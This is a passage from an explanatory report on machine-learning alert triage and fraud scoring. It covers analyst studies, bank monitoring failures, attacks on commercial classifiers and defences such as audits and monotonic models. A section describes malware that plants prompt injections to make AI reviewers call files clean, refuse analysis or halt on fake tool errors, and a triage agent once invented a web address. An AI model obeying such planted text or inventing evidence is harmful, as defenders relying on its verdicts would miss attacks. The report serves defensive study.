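Most of those interviewed wanted models to assist analysts, not replace them, and to err on the side of false alarms. But they also faced competitive pressure to adopt the models, which one engineer described as "immense". Others argued that defenders had to keep pace with attackers who also use AI. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated the triage of some suspicious logins, saying the number of alerts left no alternative.

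The interviews also suggest a problem with relying on human checks. Some participants thought only experts could reliably spot a model's mistakes, while others thought junior staff would benefit most from using one. Many wanted to see reasons and sources so they could verify a verdict, but one engineer noted that a model's reasoning can look sound even when it is wrong.

The interviews can't show how often analysts accept wrong verdicts, because they record the opinions of volunteers with an interest in the technology, and the researchers themselves included over-reliance in the list of risks. But the fear of missed attacks matches Microsoft's trial, where analysts deferred mostly to verdicts that cleared an email.

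### An AI companion in a university SOC

Analysts can behave differently with a tool they helped shape and use on their own alerts. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a triage agent that the researchers built for a large university's SOC, where two of them worked as analysts during the 14-month project. The agent, which they call a companion, looks up evidence and drafts a report with a verdict and a recommended action. It can't close an alert or change any system, so an analyst makes the final decision.

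In the first four weeks, analysts ran only three tickets (records of alerts to investigate) through the companion. Some did not trust its written summaries of what other security tools had found, and one insisted on repeating every search by hand. The researchers then had the companion attach screenshots of the original pages. Over the last four weeks of the study, analysts used it for 48% of the security operations center's tickets. They kept at least some of its screenshots in 90% of the reports on tickets handled after the change.

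An analyst can check a screenshot quickly, and the companion's text-only model could not have made it up, but it proves only what the source showed. An attacker's address can have a clean reputation, and a screenshot of the clean record does not help the analyst decide how much weight to give that record.

Banstola and colleagues compared the companion's draft verdict with the analyst's final one on 108 tickets handled by six analysts. Some of the numbers below are calculated from the study's other counts.

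| Companion's verdict | Analyst: harmless | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

In this SOC, human review worked almost entirely as a check on false alarms. The analysts changed 36 verdicts, 34 of them to something less serious, and never overturned any of the companion's 38 "harmless" verdicts. Those 38 may all have been correct, but nobody investigated the tickets independently, so the study cannot show whether the companion missed an attack.

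Many of these changes drew on knowledge that the companion lacked. Of the 26 uncertain cases that analysts closed as harmless, 15 came from the same rule, which fires when a device uses a common service that makes a private machine reachable from the internet. This would look odd in many companies, but university students do it routinely. The analysts reasonably assumed the activity was harmless, but the same assumption would help an intruder who set off that rule.

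In all seven outright disagreements, the companion labeled the alert malicious and the analyst closed the ticket as harmless. Only one was a clear machine error. The alert's background notes mentioned a known piece of malware as an example, and the companion reported it as present on the university's machine.

Banstola and colleagues regard the other six as judgement calls. In four of them, the firewall had blocked incoming traffic that matched a known attack pattern but came from a cloud provider's address with a clean reputation. The companion labelled the traffic malicious because of the pattern, while the analyst closed the ticket because nothing had got through. Both could be right, since the companion was classifying the sender's intent and the analyst was deciding whether the university had a problem.

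The researchers find the analysts' vigilance somewhat reassuring. In one case, the companion named a suspicious web address that appeared nowhere in its evidence, and an analyst caught the error by asking where the address had come from. But if an analyst had believed an invented detail, the researchers could easily have missed it too. The participants were also among the SOC's more experienced analysts, chose which tickets to give the companion, and knew that it was experimental. Trust may grow as the tool becomes routine, and towards the end of the study one participant said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

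### Are analysts' verdicts the truth?

Treating the university analysts' decisions as correct would count all seven outright disagreements as machine errors, although only one clearly was. The analysts' final reports could also sound more certain than the evidence allowed. In 26 tickets, the analyst deleted the companion's statement of uncertainty. A model later trained on these reports would be given firm labels where there had been doubt, which is one way training data can become mislabelled.

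Asking analysts for their reasons does not always settle who was right. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, gave 12 full-time analysts six cases from their own SOC, two of which were real threats. The analysts had half an hour to decide whether each case was a real threat or a false alarm and explain why, using their normal tools without AI.

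The 12 participants made the right decision in 60 of 72 cases, or 83%, but gave a valid explanation for only 22 of those 60. All 12 recognised a routine security scan as harmless, and eight could explain it. Eleven correctly dismissed alerts caused by software developers' work, but only one could say what had caused them. Some participants confirmed that they had judged this activity harmless because it felt normal.

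An analyst can be right without being able to explain why. The researchers also set a strict standard, rejecting explanations that merely repeated the alert's name or said that the security software had flagged the file. Some answers may also have been short because participants lacked time. Still, a decision based on what feels normal is hard for others to check and is likely to fail when an attack resembles everyday activity. Neither confidence nor experience reliably predicted the quality of an explanation. One participant with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest reasoning.

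The analysts also made mistakes on the real threats. Of 24 decisions about them, 19 were correct, four dismissed the threat as a false alarm and one was missing. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a SOC's own staff can wrongly dismiss a real threat even when no machine has misled them.

The researchers' answer key may be wrong about one alert. They count an alert about Windows connectivity checks as a false alarm, but a footnote describes it as "a true alarm" because that machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, nine answers marked correct should have been marked wrong, and three marked wrong should have been marked correct. The share of correct decisions would fall from 83% to 75%.

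*SIR-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that investigate security incidents, estimates that analysts under time pressure typically detect 85% to 90% of real attacks and correctly dismiss 70% to 80% of false alarms. It attributes these figures to SOC operational data without naming the source, so they are rough at best, but they still help show how imperfect labels distort a comparison.

Suppose a SOC receives 1,000 alerts, of which 40 are attacks. Its analysts recognise 85% of the attacks, or 34, and wrongly escalate 20% of the 960 harmless alerts, or 192. A perfect model would agree with them on only 802 alerts, or 80%. A model that copied all their mistakes would agree with them on every alert, but it would miss six attacks and raise 192 false alarms.

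The figures that Sophos and CrowdStrike publish for their triage systems have this weakness. Agreement is even weaker evidence when analysts see the machine's verdict before giving their own, as they did at the university, because they may simply have accepted it.

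## What do real incidents show?

In the best-documented cases, criminals succeeded without attacking a model. Staff at a retailer did not act on alerts, and two banks limited how much activity they monitored to save money. Customers of a criminal market bought stolen browser profiles to get past common fraud checks. People have also attacked scoring models directly, but the confirmed successes came from researchers.

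### Ignored alerts at Target

In November and December 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from the American retailer Target, along with personal details of up to 70 million customers. The most detailed official account is the Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014). The committee's staff worked from press reports and expert analyses while Target was still investigating.

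The intruders reportedly got into Target's network with login details stolen from a refrigeration contractor, then put card-stealing software on the shops' payment terminals. On 30 November they installed a second program to move the stolen data out of the network. Target's FireEye detection tool raised an urgent alert each time they installed a version of this program. Antivirus software had flagged the same server about two days earlier. The intruders began moving data out on 2 December, and Target's managers testified that they knew nothing of the breach until the Department of Justice contacted them on 12 December.

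The FireEye tool could have deleted the program automatically, but Target's security team had not allowed it to, so the decision was left to people, who did not respond. The alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff suggest that analysts may have taken it for a false positive if the tool raised alarms often. They don't say how many alerts the team was receiving, so this is a guess.

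The committee's staff do not mention machine learning, and they report no sign that the thieves flooded the queue or manipulated a score. The thieves sent the data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., presumably to hide it in ordinary daytime traffic, but security tools had already detected the attack by then. Two separate tools had flagged the same server within days of each other, which good triage might have noticed.

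### Alert caps at US Bank

Banks in the United States must look for signs of money laundering and send the government a suspicious activity report when they find them. US Bank, then the country's fifth-largest bank, limited its search to what a small staff could handle. In 2018, its parent company accepted the U.S. Department of Justice's account of this in the *Statement of Facts* and agreed to pay $528 million.

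From 2004, the bank's software scored each transaction once a month by how unusual it was for that customer. On the vendor's advice, the bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts instead of every alert above a set risk level. The bank was growing, but it cut that number from 1,500 a month in 2004 to 500 by 2009. The usual reason given was that a separate set of 22 rules found suspicious activity more often, but the bank also capped the six rules that raised the most alerts. In June 2013, more than 57,000 customers (possibly with some duplicates) set off alerts about wire transfers, and the bank reviewed fewer than 100 of them.

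For several years, the bank's investigators checked samples of activity just below the cut-offs, which gave the bank good evidence of what it was missing. Later, during the criminal investigation, the bank also calculated how many more alerts it should have had in a six-month period. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* gives that figure.

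| Activity the bank had not been reviewing | Result |
|---|---|
| 47 items just below the score's cut-off, tested by October 2009 | 17 led to a report (36%) |
| Samples just below the cut-offs of four rules, in the year to November 2011 | 30% to 80% led to a report |
| 24,179 additional alerts from six months | 2,121 reports, or about one for every 11 alerts |

An internal memo gives the first result as 26%, but 17 out of 47 is 36%. The rate in the last row is probably lower because those alerts did not all come from just below a cut-off, where suspicious activity should be most common. A report records a suspicion but doesn't prove a crime, so none of these figures measures how much laundering the caps let through.

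In April 2012 the bank stopped the tests because it did not have enough staff to deal with what they were finding. The employee who wrote the minutes left that reason out, partly because he knew that the regulator would disapprove. When a new manager ordered an end to the fixed number of scored alerts, staff replaced it with a score threshold chosen to still produce about 500 alerts a month, though to an outsider the threshold would have looked like a judgement about risk.

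FinCEN (2018), the US Treasury's financial crime unit, also found that the bank had capped its alerts and devoted too few resources to the work.

US Bank used an automated score, but the Justice Department does not explain how the software calculated it or whether it learned from data. The main problem was the cutoff rather than the quality of the score. If a third of the events just below the cutoff should be reported, the cutoff is too high, however well the score ranks them. Acting on a fixed number of top-ranked events can be reasonable, and Ant International does something similar with payments. But US Bank kept shrinking the number as its business grew, then stopped measuring how many suspicious events it missed.

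Nothing in these documents suggests that money launderers knew about the caps. Scott Tucker, the customer who features most prominently, did not need to exploit them. He ran an illegal payday lending business with more than $2 billion in revenue. An investigator at the bank examined the accounts in September 2011 and correctly warned supervisors that Tucker was hiding behind shell companies. The bank closed some accounts but filed no report until it received a subpoena in November 2013, and by then another $176 million had come in.

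### Unmonitored transactions at TD Bank

TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024 to charges that included conspiracy to launder money, and agreed to pay more than $1.8 billion. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank's automated monitoring left out 92% of transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, from January 2018 to April 2024. The U.S. Department of Justice says the bank intentionally excluded whole categories, including most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, a network that moves money between American bank accounts.

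TD Bank's senior executives had insisted that the budget stay flat from year to year. The bank added no new monitoring scenarios from at least 2014 to late 2022, even when it introduced new ways to pay. The scenarios appear to have been fixed rules, and neither the TD Bank account nor the US Bank account mentions machine learning. At US Bank, a higher cap on alerts would have brought more suspicious transactions to an investigator. At TD Bank, the transactions excluded from monitoring could not raise an automated alert, so neither a lower threshold nor a better ranking would have helped.

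Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through the bank between 2019 and 2023. Prosecutors attribute this to the bank's weak controls, but the gap in automated monitoring explains only part of it. The largest network, which moved more than $470 million, deposited much of its money as cash in front of branch staff. It gave employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep processing its transactions, or about 12 cents for every $1,000 it moved. In another scheme, five employees helped the launderers by issuing them dozens of ATM cards. The bank had also told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers, which removed a human check that might have made up for the missing automated ones.

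TD Bank staff called the bank an "easy target" in internal messages. The launderers may have reached the same view by trying transactions and seeing that nothing happened, without needing to know which types the monitoring software skipped.

### Stolen customer profiles on Genesis Market

Genesis Market sold criminals the means to impersonate a company's customers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Marketplace Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, from March 2018 it offered data from more than 1.5 million infected computers, including over 80 million sets of login details. Other markets sold stolen passwords, but an analyst told The Record that Genesis stood out because it sold browser fingerprints as well.

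Genesis Market sold browser fingerprints, which are combinations of details that identify a device to a website. It sold them together with cookies, the small files that websites leave in a browser to recognise a returning visitor. eucrim's *Genesis Market Taken Down* notes that the market also gave buyers the means to use the stolen data. A thief could then visit a bank's website and appear to be the victim on the victim's usual computer.

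In the earlier example, a payment from an unfamiliar device had about a 4% chance of being theft. On the same figures, a payment from a familiar device has about a 0.02% chance. A thief who convincingly copies a familiar device therefore lowers the bank's estimate by a factor of about 200. The lower estimate is correct for familiar devices in general, at least until many thieves start to copy them.

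A buyer on Genesis used values from a real customer and so avoided the impossible records that laboratory attacks often produce. This also weakens the common assumption in evasion research that fraudsters cannot control features describing the customer's device.

The Justice Department says the fingerprints and cookies got around anti-fraud systems on many websites, but it does not identify the systems or give a success rate. Some of the systems probably used machine learning and others may have used a simple rule about known devices, but the profiles could have worked against either. The market stayed in business for five years, which suggests that buyers found its goods useful, though many may have wanted only the passwords.

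Police in several countries shut the market down in April 2023. Eurojust, the EU agency for cooperation between prosecutors, reports more than 100 arrests and 200 property searches in 13 countries. Of the cases here in which criminals profited, this one most clearly shows deliberate adaptation to automated checks. Few buyers would have needed to understand those checks, because the seller had done the technical work.

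### Researchers' attacks on Proofpoint and Cylance

Two disclosures from 2019 show that commercial scoring models can have serious weaknesses. Both concern models that score emails or files directly, before any triage of alerts.

The first incident involved Proofpoint, whose software filters email for companies. The software wrote machine-learning scores into message headers, and outsiders could sometimes obtain them. Researchers at Silent Break Security collected these scores and used them to train a copy of the model, which they could then study to learn what kind of email would score well. NVD's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the product as affected up to September 2019.

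How much damage this could have done is disputed. PromptRiskDB's *ProofPoint Evasion*, which reproduces an entry from a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, says the researchers bypassed the live product, but classes the case as an exercise. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) says that the exposed figure was an interim score from a spam filter, that the product did not use that score directly to block spam, and that the filter played no part in detecting malware. It adds that most customers also used a newer filter that updates continuously and separately for each recipient, so a copy built from old scores would not work against it. Proofpoint rated the severity as low and told customers how to keep the scores from reaching outsiders.

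The second disclosure involved Cylance, an antivirus product that used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. The security company Skylight Cyber found that the network gave too much weight to certain details of a file. Adding these details to malware often made it score as harmless without changing what it did. According to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the reported success rate was about 85% of the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's own tests. The center considered the difference unimportant in practice because either rate would make evasion easy even for an unsophisticated attacker.

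Cylance learned of the problem on 18 July 2019, the day Skylight Cyber published it, and released a fix three days later. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, said this was not a "universal bypass" because it defeated only one of the product's protections, and only in some circumstances. The company made the software check for this kind of tampering, adjusted the model so that a few features could not dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

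In September, BlackBerry announced that the testing firm SE Labs had tried the researchers' techniques and some others on the updated product, which caught every altered file. The CERT Coordination Center had earlier expected the fix to stop the published technique and make similar ones harder to find, but thought that the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. The two views are compatible, because SE Labs tested only some variations and a determined attacker could go on looking for others.

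These attacks succeeded against real products that used machine learning, but none of the accounts reports that criminals used either method against a customer.

### Malware written to mislead AI reviewers

Language models have given attackers a more direct way to influence verdicts, because a model that examines a suspicious file may also read text the attacker has put there for it. Placing text in a model's input to change its behaviour is called prompt injection. Laboratory tests have shown that such text can sway a model's verdict on security logs, and malware authors have started to try it.

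In June 2025, security researchers found malware, named Skynet by its author, that contained an instruction telling any AI model to report that the file was clean. When they gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both ignored the instruction and continued the analysis (Check Point Research, *In the Wild*, 2025). The malware was apparently an unfinished prototype, and the researchers could only guess whether its author had meant the instruction seriously.

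Some later malware tries to stop the analysis instead of dictating its result. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware that begins with text about nuclear and biological weapons. The computer skips this text when it runs the program, but an AI model may refuse to read further. Other checks, such as searching for known patterns or watching what the program does, still work.

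ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a similar trick, which the company reported in September. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) links the malicious script to UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, and notes that no public report names an AI model or security product that the trick got past. A refusal lets the malware through if the system treats it as a clean result. If the system instead sends refused files to an analyst, the trick only adds to the queue, though many such files could amount to alert flooding.

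The most elaborate attempt fakes failures in the model's own tools. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) examines a program for Apple computers that steals passwords and browser data. The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as an expired session, a full disk or a lack of memory. They imitate the format of an automated analysis system, so that a triage agent might mistake them for real errors and stop its analysis. SentinelLABS attributes the program with high confidence to a group aligned with North Korea.

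SentinelLABS does not report testing whether the messages work. At the time of its report, none of the conventional scanners on VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus engines, detected the program, although Apple's built-in protection already recognised that exact file. These scanners compare code with known patterns and do not follow written instructions, so their failure to detect the program is not evidence that the messages succeeded.

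SentinelLABS also mentions two earlier cases, in the Hades and Shai-Hulud malware. The Hades case may be the same spyware that Schneier describes, so counting each published report as a separate attempt would probably overstate the total.

By October 2026 the technique had spread beyond malware. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both recipients and AI assistants. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) examined 35,878 skills, which are add-on packages for AI agents, and found that some malicious ones concealed their instructions from reviewers. Such methods are now called "AI-analysis evasion", a term that Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, applies to all real-world attempts by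 malware authors to obstruct or defeat automated AI analysis.

These cases show that attackers, including groups that work in the interests of states, are trying to mislead AI reviewers, but not that any have succeeded. The growing number of attempts is little evidence of success, because pasting a few paragraphs into a file takes almost no effort and an attacker may do it on the small chance that it helps.

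### Why the public record is thin

Few organisations have a reason to publish details of an attack their scoring missed. Doing so could embarrass them, expose them to lawsuits and show other attackers what works. US Bank's managers hid the alert caps even from their regulator, and the details became public only because of a criminal case. Companies that miss an attack through an honest mistake may never face that kind of investigation.

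A successful evasion is also hard to recognise, because the event passes as harmless and raises no alert. If the victim later discovers the damage, investigators may find out how the intruder got in without checking what score each event received. Even if they find a low score, they may be unable to tell whether the attacker caused it or it was an ordinary model error.

The known criminal attempts may be the clumsier ones. Researchers publish their successes, but a criminal who finds the same weakness has good reason to keep it secret. People find text planted in malware when they examine the file closely, which they are less likely to do if an AI reviewer has already cleared it.

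The lack of confirmed cases is some evidence against very frequent attacks, but almost none against occasional ones. Suppose, as an invented example, that attackers fool a score in 30 intrusions a year, and that victims trace 5% of these to the score and publish 5% of the ones they trace. Each intrusion then has a 1 in 400 chance of becoming public, and there is about a 93% chance that none of that year's cases does. With 1,000 such intrusions a year, that chance would fall to about 8%.

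A simpler explanation is that attackers seldom need to attack the model. The intruders at Target set off alerts and still stole the data. McAfee's head of threat intelligence called their card-stealing software "absolutely unsophisticated", though a US government official thought the opposite. Versions of it sold for around $2,000. The launderers at TD Bank handed out gift cards. Scammers who persuade customers to make a payment themselves don't have to disguise it. Check Point's researchers describe malware writing as a "conservative craft" whose practitioners reuse old code and don't change what works, so many useful tricks never become common.

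This explanation fits the known cases better than a hidden wave of attacks on models does, and it needs fewer assumptions. But its evidence comes from the same incomplete record, in which investigators can later find traces of an ignored alert but may find none of a successful evasion. Even if it correctly explains why attackers would not bother to attack models, the models may still be vulnerable. Skylight Cyber's work on Cylance suggests that some are. Genesis Market also shows that criminals will pay to get past automated checks once somebody sells them an easy way to do it.

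Attackers may also be gaining more reason to fool triage models. The thieves who breached Target in 2013 would have gained little by doing so, since staff were not acting on the alerts anyway. When a triage agent reads every alert and closes most of them, an attacker who misleads it can avoid the only review the attack would have received.

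## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Each defence addresses only some of the ways a score can fail. Hardening a payment model against altered inputs makes its score harder to manipulate, for example, but alerts mislabelled by tired analysts have to be caught another way, such as by checking closed alerts. Every defence also has drawbacks, usually more work for analysts, delays for honest customers or lower accuracy on ordinary cases.

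### Random audits of closed alerts

When software closes alerts automatically, nobody sees its mistakes. A SOC can partly fix this by sending a random sample of closed alerts to analysts, as Sophos does with AACT. The SOC doesn't have to guess how an attacker might fool the score to run this audit, but a clean result is weaker evidence than it seems.

Suppose a system closes 100,000 alerts in a month, and analysts check a random 3,000 and find no attacks. If K of the closed alerts came from attacks, the chance that the sample contains none is about 0.97^K, which falls to 5% when K is 98. So the SOC can be 95% confident only that the system wrongly closed no more than about 100 alerts. In general, if n random checks find no attacks, the share of closed alerts that came from attacks could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

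| Closed alerts checked, out of 100,000 | Misses still possible after a clean audit | Chance of sampling one particular attack alert | Work at 10 minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1,000 | 0.3% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | About 100 | 3% | 500 hours |
| 26,000 | About 10 | 26% | 4,333 hours |

The largest of these audits would occupy about 27 full-time analysts, which defeats the purpose of closing alerts automatically. The table's figures also hold only if analysts recognise every attack they check. If they recognise only 80%, 3,000 checks are equivalent to 2,400 perfect ones, and about 125 misses remain possible.

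An audit is more likely to expose an intrusion that led to several wrong closures. With a 3% sample, the chance of checking at least one of them is 14% if there are five and 50% if there are 23.

A plain random sample mostly contains the most common alert types. If a rare type accounts for 20 of the 100,000 closures, a 3% sample will more likely than not miss them all. Sampling each category separately solves this, but the SOC must then weight the results by category size. Suppose analysts check 1,000 of 99,000 common closures and find one mistake, then check 500 of 1,000 rare closures and find 10. The raw error rate is 11 in 1,500, or 0.73%. Weighting the results gives an estimate of about 99 mistakes among the common closures and 20 among the rare ones, or 0.12% overall.

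Audits measure ordinary errors much better than deliberate attacks. Ordinary errors tend to recur, so finding one in a sample can lead to a fix for many. An attacker may need only one wrong closure and can choose the type of activity whose alerts the system closes most reliably. A clean audit last month is weak evidence that the system can catch a method first used today. If the attacker has made an alert look harmless, the auditor may close it too, unless the auditor has more time or uses other logs.

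A team can find more mistakes per hour by checking events just below the threshold. At US Bank, 17 of 47 such items led to a suspicious activity report. But this misses attacks that score far below the threshold, so the team also needs to check a random sample.

### Tests with planted attacks

In an authorised test, a team runs a known attack on its own network, or replays records of one, and counts how many of the resulting alerts the system closes. The team already knows which alerts are real, so the result doesn't depend on an analyst's judgement.

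An audit estimates the share of closures that are wrong, while a test with planted attack alerts estimates the share of attack alerts that the system closes. The two shares can be very different. Suppose 10 of 100,000 alerts come from attacks and the system closes four of them. More than 99.99% of its closures are correct, and an audit of 3% of them has an 89% chance of finding none of the errors. In a test with 50 similar attack alerts, the system would close about 20.

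If the system closed none of the 50 planted alerts, its true miss rate for such attacks could still be almost 6%. Fifty alerts from a single attack also provide less evidence than one alert from each of 50 different attacks, and a team can plant only attacks it knows about.

The ALERT-BENCH study shows how such a test can work. Tsegai and colleagues replayed their recorded attack with the original times and machine names, so that agents could search the surrounding activity, and hid the correct answers until each agent had given its verdict. This was a laboratory test, so it shows that the method is practical but does not show what a working SOC would miss.

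Tests on a live network can disrupt services and add to the analysts' queue, as they did at the Illinois computing centre. They can also corrupt a system that learns from analysts' labels. An analyst who recognises a test may label its alerts harmless, which lowers the score of a real attack that uses the same method. The team therefore has to remove planted alerts from the training data and from any running record of decisions. It also has to make sure filters for approved security scans do not drop the planted alerts before they are scored.

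### Adversarial training on card payments

Audits and tests reveal evasion but do not prevent it. A team can make evasion harder with adversarial training, which adds altered attacks to the model's training data. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, using about 34 million real card payments, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The payments were made without the physical card, mostly online. Most of the researchers worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company.

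Their method has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary model of boosted trees on past payments.
2. Take some of the frauds and search for changes that lower their scores. Each change has a cost, set with the help of fraud experts, and the total must stay within a limit.
3. Update the features that depend on the changed details. If a card's spending over the past hour is 1,200 and the attack cuts the current payment from 100 to 50, the total becomes 1,150.
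4. Continue training the model with the altered frauds included, still labelled as fraud.
5. Attack the new model and repeat until its performance under attack stops improving.

The third step prevents the attack from using combinations of features that no payment could produce. Some features, such as a shop's number of recent payments, take too long to recalculate for every altered fraudulent payment, so Melo and colleagues estimated them and dropped the ones they could not estimate well.

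Each model's score is the average share of fraud it catches as its false-positive rate rises from 0 to 1%. The ordinary model scored 0.42. Moderate attacks reduced its score by about 30%, and very aggressive ones left it no better than random guessing. The adversarially trained models performed much better under attack, but scored 4% to 7% lower than the ordinary model when there was no attack. The loss was largest for models trained against the most aggressive attacks. In an earlier check on validation data, the loss had been only about 1%, so a bank could easily underestimate it.

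Adversarial training is worth that loss of performance only if enough fraud is already adapted to the model. Suppose the trained model performs equally well with and without attacks, at 4% to 7% below the ordinary model's normal level, while adapted frauds cut the ordinary model's performance by 30%. The trained model then performs better overall only if adapted frauds make up more than about 13% to 23% of all fraud. A bank that expects fewer would catch more fraud with the ordinary model, but it would be badly exposed if a stronger attack became common.

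The researchers simulated attacks offline using real payments. They could see the model's scores, which real fraudsters normally cannot, and the costs they assigned to each change were illustrative.

Zeng and colleagues provide some independent support. They tested defences against an attacker who could change only certain features and had to produce valid records. The table shows the neural network's PR-AUC under this attack.

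| Data | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping extreme values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 |
| Loans | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 |
| Simulated card payments | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 |

Clipping replaces any number far outside the usual range with the nearest ordinary value. It takes little compute, but it never helped here and twice did harm, perhaps because an extreme value is often a sign of fraud. Adversarial training made the most difference on the loan data.

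### Scores that harmless evidence cannot lower

Adversarial training protects best against attacks similar to those used in training. Adding features can never lower a monotonic model's score, so the model is guaranteed to resist attacks that only add features.

Suppose a score gives a program 5 points for stealing passwords and subtracts 1 point for each sign of ordinary software. An attacker who adds five such signs brings the score down to 0. A monotonic model never subtracts points for added features, so the score stays at 5 or rises. Formally, if x′ has at least as much of every feature as x, then f(x′) ≥ f(x), where f is the model's score. To evade the model, an attacker has to remove suspicious features, which may stop the malware from working.

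Incer, Theodorides and colleagues tested this on more than a million programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification* (2018). They kept only features that were hard for an attacker to change in at least one direction. Their model detected 62% of new malware at a false-positive rate of 1%. That detection rate was about 13% lower than an unrestricted model's, a loss they call "the cost of security".

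A similar restriction can apply to a program's behaviour. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), by researchers at Kaspersky Lab, proposes a model in which new lines in an activity log can only raise the probability of malware, so later harmless activity cannot reverse a "malware" verdict. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) describes a second way to make a model robust, using only features that an attacker can hardly change. It also proves that every robust classifier is equivalent to a monotonic one after suitable processing of its features.

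Newer designs lose less accuracy than earlier monotonic models did. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) trained MalSets on Android apps from 2021, then updated it every month with labels for the 400 apps whose predictions were least certain. MalSets turns each feature of an app into a list of numbers, keeps the highest value in each position across the lists, and adds these values up using weights that cannot be negative. Lower values from added harmless code do not replace the high ones.

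The table compares MalSets with a version that lacks the monotonic restriction, over 30 months of later apps. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 100 is perfect. In both attacks, the attacker alters every malicious app, and the altered apps also enter the monthly updates.

| | F1 without restriction | F1 of MalSets |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Attacker stops when the model calls the app harmless | 36.7 | 38.4 |
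| Attacker continues until the model is too confident to ask for a human label | 30.3 | 38.4 |

No attacker got a detected app past MalSets by adding code. But without an attack, MalSets' F1 was 20% lower than that of the unrestricted design, and older types of monotonic model lost 23% to 65% compared with their ordinary versions. MalSets did better than the unrestricted design only when the attacker altered all the malware, and the advantage was small unless the attacker also avoided human labelling. MalSets' guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who remove suspicious features or poison the training data.

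Monotonic models are among the few defences here with evidence from live use. Microsoft began using them in its antivirus product in late 2018 and later ran three. They detect less malware overall than its ordinary models, so Microsoft runs both kinds together. One monotonic model protected an average of 200,000 devices a month from malware that no other model caught. This figure is Microsoft's own and doesn't show how much of that malware was deliberately disguised. Microsoft also doesn't give a false alarm rate, which an extra model normally increases.

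The guarantee holds only if the assumptions about what attackers can add are correct. Incer and colleagues kept digital signatures as evidence because malware authors struggle to get a trusted organisation to sign their programs. But Microsoft describes criminals who pose as registered businesses to obtain trusted certificates, and its monotonic models ignore signatures.

All these studies concern malware detection. Alert triage depends much more on harmless explanations, and a model that could not treat a regular nightly backup as evidence that an alert is harmless would close far fewer alerts. Likewise, a bank that ignored familiar devices would have to stop more honest customers. A reasonable compromise is to restrict only the evidence that outsiders can easily add or imitate, but none of these studies tests this on alerts or payments.

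### Rules that no score can override

A fixed rule can limit the damage from a wrong score without changing the model. In the EU, for example, a low risk score can exempt a payment from strong authentication only if the payment is €500 or less. A SOC could similarly forbid software to close any alert about the accounts that control its whole network. If such alerts made up 500 of 100,000 monthly closures, analysts would need about 83 hours a month to review them at ten minutes each.

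Such rules are easy to understand and check, and an attacker cannot get around them by lowering a score. But a rule covers only what its writers foresaw, and an attacker who knows the rule can stay just outside its conditions. If outsiders can easily trigger a rule that requires human review, they can also use it for alert flooding. These rules are therefore best suited to events that rarely occur in normal activity and would be very harmful to miss.

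A rule that excludes events from review is just as absolute, as with the payments that TD Bank left out of its monitoring.

### Limiting what outsiders learn

Attackers improve their methods by trying something and observing the result. Malware authors used to test new versions privately against antivirus software until one passed. Microsoft moved much of its scoring to its own servers, so attackers must either release malware untested or test it where Microsoft can watch. Microsoft gives no measurement of how much this helps. Proofpoint's software, by contrast, exposed its scores in email headers, where attackers could read them.

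Hiding the exact score makes evasion harder, but attackers can still often succeed. In the Android experiments, Herzog and colleagues let attackers make up to 100 additions to each malicious app. Against models without monotonic protection, an attacker who saw only the verdicts and added harmless code at random got an average of 62% of the previously detected malware through. An attacker with full knowledge of the model got 96% through. Two methods that used the score got 61% and 90% through, so seeing the score helped only if the attacker used it well.

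Real systems can make each attempt riskier by limiting repeated tries or blocking the account, but a bank cannot hide whether a payment went through. It can withhold the score and the reasons, and give the same general explanation for every refusal, but this makes it harder for honest customers to find out what went wrong. Where the law lets customers contest an automated decision, the bank also needs staff who can look at the real reasons.

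### Slower learning from new labels

A fraud team can reduce poisoning and honest labelling errors by waiting before it labels an apparently harmless event legitimate. With reporting delays like Ant International's, a bank that retrains its model after 30 days would mislabel as legitimate about a third of the frauds that customers eventually report. Waiting 90 days would cut that share to about 6%.

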